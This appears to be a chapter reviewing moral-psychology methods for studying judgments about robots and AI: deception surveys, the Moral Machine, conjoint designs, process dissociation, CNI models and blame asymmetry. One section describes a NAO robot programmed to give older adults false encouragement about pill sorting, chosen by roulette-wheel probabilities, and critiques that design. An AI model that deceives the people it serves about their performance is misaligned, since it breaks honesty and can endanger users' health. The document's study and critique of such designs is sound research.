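The team later tried to separate age from risk. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues added a Connect Four game against a 70-year-old and a risky task for a child. Because small children don't normally sort medication, the risky task involved a swimming teacher who promises to catch a child jumping into the deep end but does not intend to. Each respondent read all four scenarios in random order, answered yes-or-no questions, rated their confidence and explained their reasons. In January 2023, 86 people gave usable answers about a human helper. The table shows how often they accepted deception.

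| | Older adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Risky task | 24% (pill sorting) | 29% (swimming) |
| Connect Four | 62% | 71% |

With age held constant, acceptance was 38 percentage points lower in the risky task for the older adult and 42 points lower for the child. The difference between the ages was much smaller, so age cannot explain most of the strictness about pills. Cruz and colleagues also gave two more groups the scenarios with a robot as the deceiver, and most answers again opposed deception in both risky tasks.

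These percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The 24% for pill sorting comes from 613 answers by 86 respondents, so one person who never accepts lying adds about seven refusals. The statistical test treats each answer as if it came from a different person. The gap between the tasks is too large for this to explain, but the tiny *p*-values that Cruz and colleagues report overstate the evidence.

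The written reasons show that the swimming lesson was a poor match for pill sorting. Among people who rejected all deception about the pills, 48.1% mentioned serious harm or death. Among those who rejected it in the swimming lesson, only 8.3% did, while 37.5% called it cruel or traumatic and 37.5% said the child would stop trusting adults. A child who lands in the water knows at once that the teacher lied, whereas an older adult may never find out that the praise was false. People who opposed the swimming teacher mostly objected to a betrayal. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the two scenarios are not exactly analogous and that even a trivial difference in wording, such as the word "game", could have influenced the answers.

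The two Connect Four games also had similar figures, but people gave different reasons. People who opposed letting the 70-year-old win sometimes called it insulting and patronising. Those who opposed letting the child win worried about character and about learning to lose.

Cruz and colleagues could not draw a specific conclusion about mood or performance, but in their totals for pill sorting, mood made almost no difference and performance seems to have made some. Of 85 respondents, 23 accepted false encouragement for an older adult who was sorting well and calm, 24 for one who was sorting well but frustrated, and 15 for one who was frustrated and sorting badly. Mood seems to have mattered more at the pool, where 42 accepted the false promise to a calm child who was doing well and 24 accepted the same promise to a frustrated one. The written reasons fit this pattern, since ten people mentioned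 calmness when they explained their answers about swimming and only one did so about the pills. A factor that matters in one task may thus be irrelevant in another, and results about mood from the pool alone would have been a poor guide for programming a pill-sorting robot.

### From survey answers to a robot

The robot is a NAO, a small humanoid. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues programmed it with *case-based reasoning*, a method that handles a new situation by looking up a similar case and reusing its decision. They built the cases from the 2020 surveys, with one set for lay opinion and one for each of the five theories.

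Each case has an index and a content. The index consists of two facts, whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor and whether the person is calm or frustrated. This allows four combinations. The content is a set of probabilities, derived from the survey, for deceiving the person and for telling the truth. During a session the robot works through the following steps:

1. It uses the set of cases that the researchers have selected in advance, for example the utilitarian one.
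2. It registers the person's performance and mood.
3. It finds the case whose index is closest to the current situation. With two yes-or-no features and a case for every combination, there is always an exact match.
4. It chooses between deception and truth by *roulette wheel selection*. The computer in effect spins a wheel on which each action has a slice as large as its probability.
5. It picks a gesture for that action, using probabilities that the researchers set themselves so that the robot does not keep repeating one movement.

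In Chen and colleagues' example, an older adult has made one mistake but is calm and still performing acceptably. The wheel lands on deception, and the robot performs a gesture called Happy Motion 1 as false encouragement.

A wheel is a sensible way to vary gestures but a strange way to decide whether to lie. Suppose the probability of deceiving equals the share of respondents who accepted deception. In the 2023 survey, 15 of 85 people accepted it for a frustrated adult who was sorting badly, so the robot would give false encouragement in about one of every six rounds. Over ten rounds, it would have an 86% chance of doing so at least once, although the other 70 respondents were against it every time. The 15 who accepted the deception presumably did not mean that the robot should lie now and then, and some may have meant only that lying would be excusable.

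A robot that followed the majority would tell this person the truth in every round. Its choices would no longer reflect how divided people were, but designers could use that information separately, for instance by having the robot call a human helper when opinion is almost evenly split. Random choice would then affect only the gestures.

The architecture also omits the part of the 2019 idea meant to resolve conflicts between theories. Chen and colleagues describe moral emotions as a future extension, and the researchers select the theory before the session starts. If the utilitarian cases favour false praise and the Kantian ones forbid it, the robot cannot resolve the conflict, and its behaviour depends on which set of cases the researchers chose.

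### Lay people or experts

In *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* (2022), Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner discuss whose answers should go into the robot and find serious objections to both groups.

One reason to consult lay people is that the robot will work among them. Chen and colleagues wanted its behaviour to be acceptable to users, and ordinary people know better than philosophers what they find acceptable. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner add that many people may not want others to treat them strictly by the rules, and may sometimes prefer comfort to honesty. The main objection is that common practice can be wrong. Even if most drivers exceed the speed limit and see nothing wrong with it, that does not make speeding ethical. Lay opinion also changes over time and may differ between groups, so a designer has to decide which public to ask. The Mechanical Turk respondents in the 2023 surveys were about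 40 years old on average, whereas the robot might deceive older adults learning to sort pills. Those older adults, especially any with failing memories, have more reason than the respondents to object to false praise or to welcome it.

Experts are used to giving reasons and checking them for consistency, which should help them notice when a popular habit has no justification. But philosophers have argued since Socrates about whether anyone can be an expert in ethics. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner counted people as experts if they had a job teaching ethics, a criterion they call imperfect. A professor who has taught Kant for 20 years may know nothing about memory loss or robots. Experts also disagree profoundly with each other. The team asked them to answer on behalf of ethical theories, which avoided averaging their opinions but left it with five sets of expert answers and no agreed way to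 choose among them.

Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner suggest looking for acts that both lay people and experts approve of, which they argue are more likely to be right. This is reasonable unless the two groups share the same mistakes, which is hard to rule out because both may have absorbed the same customs. When people cannot agree, the robot could do something that at least some of them would consider reasonable. Borenstein and his colleagues think this is easier to defend when little is at stake. By that standard, the roulette wheel might be tolerable in a board game but not in pill sorting.

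In the 2020 results, lay people and four of the five theories were stricter about the pills than about the game when performance was poor. This shared pattern does not establish overlap, because McNemar's test measures only the difference between the tasks. Two groups can both be stricter about pills even if most of one group accepts false praise there and most of the other rejects it. To program the robot, a designer needs to know how many people in each group accept deception in pill sorting and how many gave uncertain answers.

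All the answers from 2020 were also about human helpers. Borenstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was largely an open question whether such judgments carry over to robots, and the later surveys, in which a robot did the deceiving, were meant to answer it. The case base came from the earlier answers, so the NAO's behaviour rests on the assumption that judgments about human helpers also apply to robots.

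### No published trial with people

Chen and colleagues planned to test the robot with people in both tasks, ideally face to face and also through focus groups. Penn State's project page, *Do the Right Thing*, describes the same two tests and lists the work as finished in January 2024, with $400,000 in funding from the US National Science Foundation. Arkin's publication list, which runs to April 2026, contains no trial of this robot with people.

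The project's later work is mostly surveys. *What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared 82 people's answers about a robot deceiver with those of six language models from 2023. The closest later work involving people and lying robots is probably Kantwon Rogers's dissertation, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (2024), which studies how people respond to robots that lie for someone's benefit. Rogers also worked on the 2023 survey and the comparison with language models.

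In *A Metaethical Reflection*, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner (2022) conclude that there are still too many technical and other concerns to deploy a robot that tries to reason about ethics like a human. They recommend involving people with disabilities and other under-represented groups directly in the design. Practising the sorting task with sweets or dummy tablets would remove the danger of a wrong dose, but researchers would still have to tell participants afterwards that the robot had lied to them.

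Such a trial could also test the assumption behind the dilemma, that honest feedback makes people give up. One group could hear false praise, another only a count of their mistakes, and a third an honest count with encouragement and help. If the third group practised as long as the first and sorted more accurately, designers would have no reason to build a robot that lies to people about how well they sorted the pills.

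## Building a set of scenarios that isolates what drives a choice

Suppose 70% of the people who read the repaired medicine case want the robot to tell the nurse. The case includes an 81-year-old man, a drug that prevents blood clots, two refusals and a request for secrecy, and any of these details may have determined their answers. To measure the effect of the secrecy request, a researcher can write a second version that leaves out only that request. If 90% of a comparable group who read that version want the robot to tell the nurse, the request probably lowers support by about 20 percentage points.

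That figure holds only for this man and this drug. If he were refusing a vitamin pill, the request might matter far more. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten features with two versions each give 1,024 scenarios. Comparing a few scenarios that differ in many ways at once does not help either, as the pill-sorting task and the board game showed.

### Varying many features at random

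In a *conjoint design*, a computer builds each scenario by choosing its features at random. One participant might read about a 70-year-old who refuses a vitamin and asks for secrecy, and another about a 90-year-old who refuses a heart drug and doesn't ask for secrecy. Because the features are chosen at random, scenarios with a request for secrecy have, on average, the same mix of ages and drugs as scenarios without one. The researcher can therefore compare the answers to these two groups directly, even if hardly anyone has read any particular combination. But randomising does not control what readers infer from a feature. Some will assume that a 90-year-old man has a failing memory, so every version should state that his mind is clear.

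The usual measure is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), the change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes from one value to another, averaged over the combinations of the other features. The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Risk from missing the dose | Did he ask for secrecy? | Chose "tell the nurse" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
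| Minor | No | 60% |
| Minor | Yes | 20% |
| Serious | No | 90% |
| Serious | Yes | 80% |

The request lowers support for telling the nurse by 40 points when the risk is minor and by 10 points when it is serious. If the two risk levels are equally common in the study, the AMCE of the request is the average of −40 and −10, which is −25 points, or −0.25. The AMCE of a serious risk is the average of 30 and 60, which is 45 points, or +0.45.

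The effect of the request depends on the risk, which researchers call an *interaction*, so the average of −25 describes neither kind of case well. The AMCE also depends on the mix of scenarios. If nine in ten scenarios involved a serious risk, the AMCE of the request would be 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−40), or −13 points, even if people's choices in each kind of case stayed the same. A researcher who wants a figure for a particular ward should therefore draw the risks in roughly the proportions that occur there.

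A small AMCE can still be informative. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), participants saw 13 pairs of AI descriptions and chose which AI in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. Each pair showed seven of 11 possible features. Describing an AI as "somewhat" rather than "not at all" autonomous had an AMCE of 0.062, so it made people 6.2 percentage points more likely to choose that AI. The analysis covered 30,238 descriptions and accounted for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other, which Cruz and colleagues' test did not do.

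### The Moral Machine

The largest conjoint study of moral choices is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users saw pictures of a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident. It could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred and could not choose "neither" or "it does not matter".

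The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned who was in each group: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, men or women, young or old, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two focused on each of the six group factors and one entirely random. The computer chose the other three factors at random in every dilemma. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so users almost never saw the same one twice.

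The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49, meaning that the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. It does not mean that 49% of users favoured the young. When a younger group faces an older one and the car can spare only one of them, the two probabilities add up to 1, so they are about 0.745 and 0.255. Users therefore spared the young in about three out of four such dilemmas.

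An average near zero could come from two groups with opposite preferences. Awad and colleagues checked for this among the 492,921 users who had answered questions about themselves, dividing them by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these divisions produced groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. Differences between countries were larger. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one made up largely of Latin American countries.

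The averages can also miss combinations of features that matter together. According to *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), even a simple coding of the Moral Machine data yields more than 11,000 three-way interactions. A user might favour the young only when they are pedestrians crossing legally, and the AMCE for age would not reveal this. Researchers with 40 million answers can search for such patterns afterwards, but in a study with 200 participants they have to decide in advance which combinations to test.

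The users chose to take part, as in the trolley survey of 42 countries, and Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. Awad and colleagues also told users exactly who would die and who each character was, although a real car would have to guess both. Co-author Azim Shariff told Inside Science that the same trade-offs arise without any dramatic dilemma. A car's position in its lane seems harmless on each trip, but over millions of trips it affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die. Awad gave the further example of robot caregivers, which may have to trade safety against privacy and autonomy. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* also uses the published country figures as a standard for checking the choices of models that run robots.

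### Letting people treat everyone equally

Users who thought a car should ignore gender could not choose that answer. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose whom a car should save, such as men or women, while the other could also choose to treat the lives of both equally. In the first group, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

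These figures are compatible. Someone who thinks that gender should not count may still save the woman if forced to pick. A forced choice shows which option people prefer when they have to pick, but not whether they want a machine to act on that preference. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that made users choose between black and white people. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but it would not follow that people want cars to decide whom to save by race.

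In a reply published alongside the criticism, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. It could just as accurately have described a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering wording with 843 Americans, offering a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that this lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. Even so, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status, so wording cannot explain the result for these three. However, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people crossing illegally.

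Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine users could have ignored age. Every dilemma varied at least two factors, so a user could have decided by another one, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. Finally, they published data from a page that users could visit after their 13 decisions. It had a slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness and social status, although in the dilemmas people had favoured those of higher status. For age, however, users clearly leaned towards saving the young.

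The two teams largely agree that people do not want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. They disagree about age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly. The sliders are weaker evidence on this point than their number suggests, because each one started at an estimate based on the user's own forced choices, and people who adjust a number tend to stay close to where it started. The samples also differed, because Bigman and Gray recruited people to resemble the British and American populations. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people from one sample to each format, with equally blunt wording for every option.

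"Treat equally" also leaves open what the car should do when it cannot save everyone. It might toss a coin or save the larger group. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as the number of lives and whether it had to swerve, over one that also considered age, gender and status. A study of care robots should word the equal option as an action, such as "go to whichever resident called first".

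### Compromises and other ways out

People may also want to give each side part of what it wants. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, about half drawn from film plots and the rest from situations that AI systems might face. One new option was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other reframed the conflict, for instance by involving someone left out of the original options. In the medicine case, a compromise might be to tell the nurse about the refusal and ask her not to press him. A reframed option might be to call the daughter he trusts.

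Five people judged each dilemma, and Choi and colleagues took the majority's choice. Where humans had written the new options, the compromise won 34.8% of the dilemmas and the reframed option 25.6%. Their combined 60.4% is not a clear rejection of the original choices, because random picks among four options would give the two new ones 50%. Only the compromise was clearly more popular than chance would predict. Choi and colleagues also found that people rarely chose either new option in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security.

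Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Guzmán and colleagues (2022) in which 1,745 participants judged a wartime dilemma with intermediate options. In at least one condition, 71% of them chose an option that partly satisfied both values. A two-option version would have misclassified these people as siding entirely with one value.

A single compromise, like the offer to bring the tablet back after lunch, does not reveal which value the participant puts first. Offering a range of compromises solves this. The robot could tell the nurse now, in one hour, in three hours or at the end of the day, with the risk of a stroke rising as time passes. The delay the participant chooses then shows how much risk they will accept to protect his privacy.

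It also matters who writes the extra options. Choi and colleagues tested 15 language models, which picked one of the two new options in 41.0% of the dilemmas when humans wrote the options and in 82.0% when GPT-5 did. The human judges showed almost no difference. GPT-5 and the human writers worked on different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. Still, anyone who compares people with models should avoid having a model write the options.

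### One answer, several motives

A well-designed conjoint study can show that people respond to the risk of a stroke, but not why. Someone who wants the nurse to be told may care about the man, believe that staff must always report a refusal, or worry about who will be blamed. The same problem affects sacrificial dilemmas, where researchers have often inferred people's motives from their answers alone.

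In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane argues that ordinary morality explains most "utilitarian" answers. Most people don't think moral rules are absolute. They think lying is wrong but would lie to stop a murder, and they think people should rescue others in an emergency if they can. Someone with these views may push one man off a bridge to save five without wanting to maximise anything. A real utilitarian would also kill one person to save two, or 50 to save 51, and would regard this as a duty. Kahane expects that very few people would agree. He also points out that most participants accept the sacrifice in some dilemmas and refuse it in others, which would make no sense if they had given up the rule against killing.

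Kahane's argument suggests varying how many people the sacrifice would save, to see where support begins, and asking separately whether the sacrifice is allowed and whether it is required. Researchers should also check what each dilemma contains. One widely used set included a dilemma about murdering an annoying architect, and studies counted approval of the murder as utilitarian. Other dilemmas in the set let participants save their own lives, or involved a victim who would have died anyway.

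Later studies tried to remove bad items by keeping only dilemmas on which people disagreed. This excluded the architect dilemma, but it also excluded one about killing a patient and using his organs to save five others, because almost everyone rejects the killing. That dilemma separates the two theories very well, so how much people disagree about a dilemma is a poor guide to whether it sets the theories against each other.

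*On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with the classic design. First, accepting the sacrifice means rejecting the rule, so when fewer people accept the sacrifice, researchers cannot tell whether people care less about the outcome or more about the rule. Second, obeying the rule always means doing nothing, so researchers can mistake reluctance to get involved for belief in the rule.

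### Process dissociation

In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) addressed the first of these problems with *process dissociation*, a method from memory research. It requires two versions of each dilemma. In *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) give the example of a driver who cannot brake in time for a young mother carrying a child and can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. This version is *incongruent*, because concern for the outcome is a reason to swerve and the rule against harming people is a reason not to. In the *congruent* version, a group of children stands where the old lady stood. Swerving would now break the rule and also do more harm than driving on, so both are reasons not to swerve.

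The method models each answer as the result of up to two steps. Concern for the outcome determines the answer with probability U. If it does not, aversion to causing harm determines the answer with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm.

In a congruent dilemma, a person rejects the harm if either motive decides:

p(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

In an incongruent dilemma, concern for the outcome leads the person to accept the harm, so they reject it only if aversion to harm decides:

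p(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U alone, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = p(reject, congruent) − p(reject, incongruent)

D = p(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects harm in 80% of the congruent dilemmas and 50% of the incongruent ones. Then U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and D = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. Another person rejects harm in 55% of the congruent dilemmas and 50% of the incongruent ones, which gives U = 0.05 and D = 0.53. This person's answers hardly depend on whether the harm does any good. In a traditional study, which uses only incongruent dilemmas, both people would score 50%.

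Conway and Gawronski found that keeping people's minds busy with another task lowered U and left D unchanged, while encouraging empathy raised D and left U unchanged. Ludwig and colleagues found that D was higher and U was lower when harm was a means to saving others than when it was a side effect. The traditional percentage combined these two changes into one number.

The estimates are rough for any one person. *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking*, for example, used ten dilemmas of each type, so one different answer changes a participant's U by about 0.1. Kahane's objection also still applies, because U shows that consequences affect a person's answers, and ordinary morality takes consequences into account too. D is even harder to interpret, because a high score may come from horror at the act, belief in a rule or reluctance to do anything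 at all.

### The CNI model

The CNI model separates that reluctance from obedience to rules by adding dilemmas in which a rule requires action. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues used a scenario about a police officer and the torture of a suspect. Its four versions appear below with invented percentages.

| Possible action | Moral rule | Do the benefits of acting exceed the costs? | People who act (invented) |
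|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a suspect to find kidnapped children | Forbids it | Yes | 30% |
| Torture a suspect to find stolen paintings | Forbids it | No | 10% |
| Stop a partner's torture over stolen paintings | Demands it | Yes | 70% |
| Stop a partner's torture over kidnapped children | Demands it | No | 50% |

The model assumes that consequences decide an answer with probability C. If they do not, the moral rule decides with probability N. If neither decides, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. For the first row, this gives:

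p(act) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

The parameters follow from the differences between rows. Whether the rule demands or forbids action, action is 20 percentage points more common when its benefits exceed its costs, so C = 0.20. That leaves 80% of answers. When costs exceed benefits, action is 40 points more common if the rule demands it than if the rule forbids it, so N = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. The remaining 40% of answers follow neither consequences nor rules. They consist of the 10% who would torture someone over paintings and another 30% who do nothing, so I = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Real data never fit this exactly, so researchers use software to find the values that come closest to all four percentages, and a statistical test to check whether the fit is acceptable.

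Process dissociation would use only the first two rows, which give U = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and D = 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. This value of D suggests a very strong commitment to the rule. The CNI model splits it into a moderate response to rules (0.50) and a strong preference for doing nothing (0.75), since 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.875.

Separating the influences on a choice can change how a finding is interpreted. Earlier studies had described people with psychopathy as making more utilitarian judgments. In a discussion on Minds Online, Gawronski wrote that this description was misleading because, in his team's analyses, these people were less sensitive to consequences, less sensitive to norms and more willing to act regardless of either. He added that the set of dilemmas was too small to estimate these three tendencies for individual people.

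### Whether people see the dilemma as the researcher does

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, reject the model's central distinction between following norms and preferring inaction. They argue that "First, do no harm" is a moral rule and that anyone who follows it will often do nothing, which the model would record as a preference for inaction. Gawronski and colleagues accept that inaction can have a moral basis, but reply that the two patterns still differ because only a person with a high N (sensitivity to norms) acts when a rule demands it. That seems right, but if inaction can have a moral basis, the I parameter (preference for inaction) should not be read as mere passivity.

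Baron and Goodwin also doubt that the four versions are comparable. Most people think that killing a patient for his organs is much worse than failing to stop another surgeon from doing it, so the rule that demands action is weaker than the rule that forbids it. Stopping a colleague also has additional consequences, such as retaliation or damage to the chain of command. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the difference in strength is a finding, which the model captures through N and I. Their reply does not address the additional consequences, which change what C and N measure.

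The most damaging criticism is that participants may disagree with the researchers about what the dilemma is. In one scenario, a government can pay a ransom to save a journalist, but the money will buy weapons that kill more people. The researchers assumed that a moral rule favours saving the journalist. A participant might instead believe in a rule against paying ransoms, or think that the journalist's public beheading would have worse effects than the weapons.

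Baron and Goodwin gave 100 people five scenarios and also asked them which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. Two scenarios came from the original CNI research. In versions of these where the rule and the outcome were supposed to favour the same option, between 26% and 40% of participants chose the other one. Going by participants' own judgements of the rule and the outcome, only 4% to 9% chose an option that both opposed. Some had thought of other solutions, such as putting an infectious student in quarantine. Baron and Goodwin argue in a later response that the model depends on these odd answers, so a group that only reads ambiguous scenarios differently may seem to have different moral priorities.

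Gawronski and colleagues answer that the model only describes how responses change between versions, not what people are thinking. But researchers use it to conclude that one group cares more about moral norms than another, which follows only if both groups see the same norms. Asking participants which option the rule and the outcome favour is a sensible check, though they may adjust their views to suit their choice. In 644 answers to dilemmas designed as conflicts, the participant thought that rule and outcome favoured the same option, and in 94% of these the participant had chosen that option. It is safer to have a separate group rate the scenarios first, and then to discard those that people read in different ways. Baron and Goodwin also found that one scenario produced most of an effect reported in the original research, so variation between scenarios is a statistical problem too.

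### Implausible and missing details

Even a reader who agrees about the rule may not believe the story. The footbridge dilemma assumes that a large man's body will certainly stop a trolley. A participant who doubts this expects that pushing him will result in six deaths instead of one, and will refuse out of concern for the outcome, but the researcher will record a deontological choice. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, report earlier findings that people were less willing to break a moral rule when the options or their consequences seemed implausible. Participants also don't always react to these dilemmas as they would to real deaths. In a study that Körner and Deutsch cite, about a third of participants found the trolley dilemma amusing, and about two thirds found the footbridge dilemma amusing.

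Setting a dilemma in current events does not make the action in it plausible. In January 2021, Carron, Blanc and Brigaud gave 140 French participants a dilemma set either in the Covid-19 pandemic or outside it (*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, 2022). The pandemic version did not produce more utilitarian answers. In a second experiment, they also varied how plausible the sacrifice was as a way of saving people. Participants were more willing to make the sacrifice when it was plausible, and the pandemic setting again made no difference.

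Leaving out details has a similar effect. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* compared 334 psychology students who read either three full scenarios or only the questions about them. Reading the full text made students more willing to carry out the sacrifice, partly because the act seemed more plausible, but did not change how acceptable they found it. The full text stated that the sacrifice was the only way to save five people, whereas students who saw only the questions could imagine alternatives such as shouting a warning.

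Körner and Deutsch took their scenarios from real events. In one, the head of a French agency in 2007 must decide whether test hospitals should adopt a new definition of death for organ donors. More patients would receive organs, but a few donors might have survived with further treatment. In two studies with 789 participants in total, people found such dilemmas more realistic, less absurd and more involving than the usual ones. The collection also helps to separate following moral rules from preferring inaction, because the utilitarian choice requires action in 16 of its 22 dilemmas about killing or saving, and the deontological choice does in the other six.

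Dilemmas based on real events have their own problems. Körner and Deutsch classify eight of the 22 dilemmas as feeling outdated, including one about cannibalism on a lifeboat. In five of the 22, the person deciding is among those who benefit, so self-interest could explain a utilitarian answer. Kahane described this fault, among others, in the older set. The events also differ in dozens of ways, so comparing the answers to two of them cannot show which difference affected the answers.

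A researcher studying care robots could start from a care home's records of residents refusing medicine, remove anything that identifies the resident, and vary only one or two features of each case. The researcher then needs to check that each changed version is still plausible. Replacing the clot-preventing drug with a vitamin lowers the stakes as intended, but it also makes the half-hour deadline absurd, and a nurse who read that version would stop believing the rest of the scenario.

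## Who decides, who is judged and which question is asked

After writing the medicine scenario, the researcher has to give the participant a role in it. Participants can imagine that they are the carer, or judge a carer or robot that has already acted. They can also decide for another person, for instance as a son choosing for a father who can no longer speak, or instruct the robot before it starts work.

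Participants consider different things in each role. Someone who imagines acting may think about their own guilt if the man has a stroke, while a son has to guess what his father would have wanted. Instructing the robot means setting a rule for every resident who refuses a tablet, so a participant might want it to report all refusals even if they would have kept this man's secret themselves. A participant who judges afterwards can regret the choice but excuse whoever made it.

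### Permissibility, wrongness and blame

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme from moral psychology to separate moral questions that sound alike. *Permissibility* is about whether the rules allow an option, and people can judge it before anyone has acted. *Wrongness* is about an intentional act. *Blame* is about the agent who acted, and depends on how far they caused the harm, whether they intended it, their reasons and whether they could have prevented it.

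Suppose the robot tells the nurse because a technician ticked the wrong box during installation. A resident could think that nobody should have told the nurse and still not blame the robot.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) shows how much the choice of question can matter. People in the United States, Japan and Germany judged an action by either a human or a robot pilot. They found it about equally wrong in both cases but held the human pilot much more responsible. The gap in responsibility was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. A researcher who asked only about wrongness would have concluded that people judge human and robot pilots alike. The robot's average responsibility rating was still above the scale's midpoint, so participants did not simply dismiss the idea that a machine could be responsible.

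### One miner or four

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues were the first to find that people judge humans and robots differently in a trolley-type dilemma. Their *Sacrifice one for the good of many?* (2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people, who judged a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save four. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, and far fewer called it wrong when a robot made it. They blamed a human considerably more for making the sacrifice than for holding back, but blamed a robot almost as much for holding back as for acting.

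Researchers often shorten this to "people blame robots more for not making the sacrifice", which could mean more than they blame humans for not making it, or more than they blame robots for making it. The experiments test whether making the sacrifice, rather than not making it, changes blame by a different amount for robots than for humans, so they don't test either reading directly.

In a 2016 follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz describe a coal mine where a repairman, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" or an equally advanced AI is checking the rail controls. A train without brakes is about to hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Switching it to a side rail would slow it down, but it would kill a miner working there. Participants learned whether or not the repairman or machine had switched the train. They then said whether that decision was morally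 wrong, explained their answer, and used a slider to rate how much blame the repairman or machine deserved.

In the first experiment, with 633 people, the text came with drawings. When the wording was neutral, participants gave the repairman 47.9 points of blame for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone, a difference of 20.1 points. They gave a mechanical-looking robot 24.0 points for switching the train and 31.4 for leaving it alone, a difference of −7.4 points. The *human-robot asymmetry* is the first difference minus the second, 20.1 − (−7.4) = 27.5 points. The table shows the same calculation for all three experiments.

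| Experiment | Extra blame for acting: human | Extra blame for acting: robot | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 20.1 | −7.4 | 27.5 |
| 2, mechanical robot | 18.1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 3, text only | 30.7 | about 0 | about 31 |
| 3, picture of mechanical robot | 17.7 | −5.1 | 22.8 |

People blamed the human repairman more for acting in every experiment, but the results for the robot were less consistent. Malle and Scheutz call the second experiment, the largest with 941 people, a failure to replicate. In the third, with 423 people, the *p*-value for the illustrated version was 0.08. They report 0.031 for the text-only version, but this appears to be a one-sided value, since their test statistic gives about 0.06 in a two-sided test. Only the first experiment clearly passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

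Malle and Scheutz suggest that people find the sacrifice more acceptable from a mechanical robot because they imagine it as more rational and less affected by guilt or concern for its reputation. This would explain why people blame a robot less than a person for acting, and the raw figures from the first experiment seem to fit. The robot that switched the train received 23.9 points less blame than the repairman who did the same, while the robot that did nothing received only 3.6 points more than the repairman who did nothing.

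However, 35.5% of participants in that experiment said that artificial agents cannot be blamed, and these people often set the slider to zero. A zero could mean "it did the right thing" or "a machine can't deserve blame". If all of these participants had chosen zero, the average among everyone else would have been about 37 points for the robot that switched the train and 49 for the robot that did nothing. The asymmetry would then come mostly from harshness towards the robot that did nothing. Leaving these participants out did not change the size of the asymmetry much, but it does change how the asymmetry should be explained.

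Answers to the wrongness question showed no clear asymmetry in any of the three experiments. On other questions, participants blamed the repairman more when he switched the train than when he did not, but also rated him as more intelligent and trustworthy.

### Replications and other tasks

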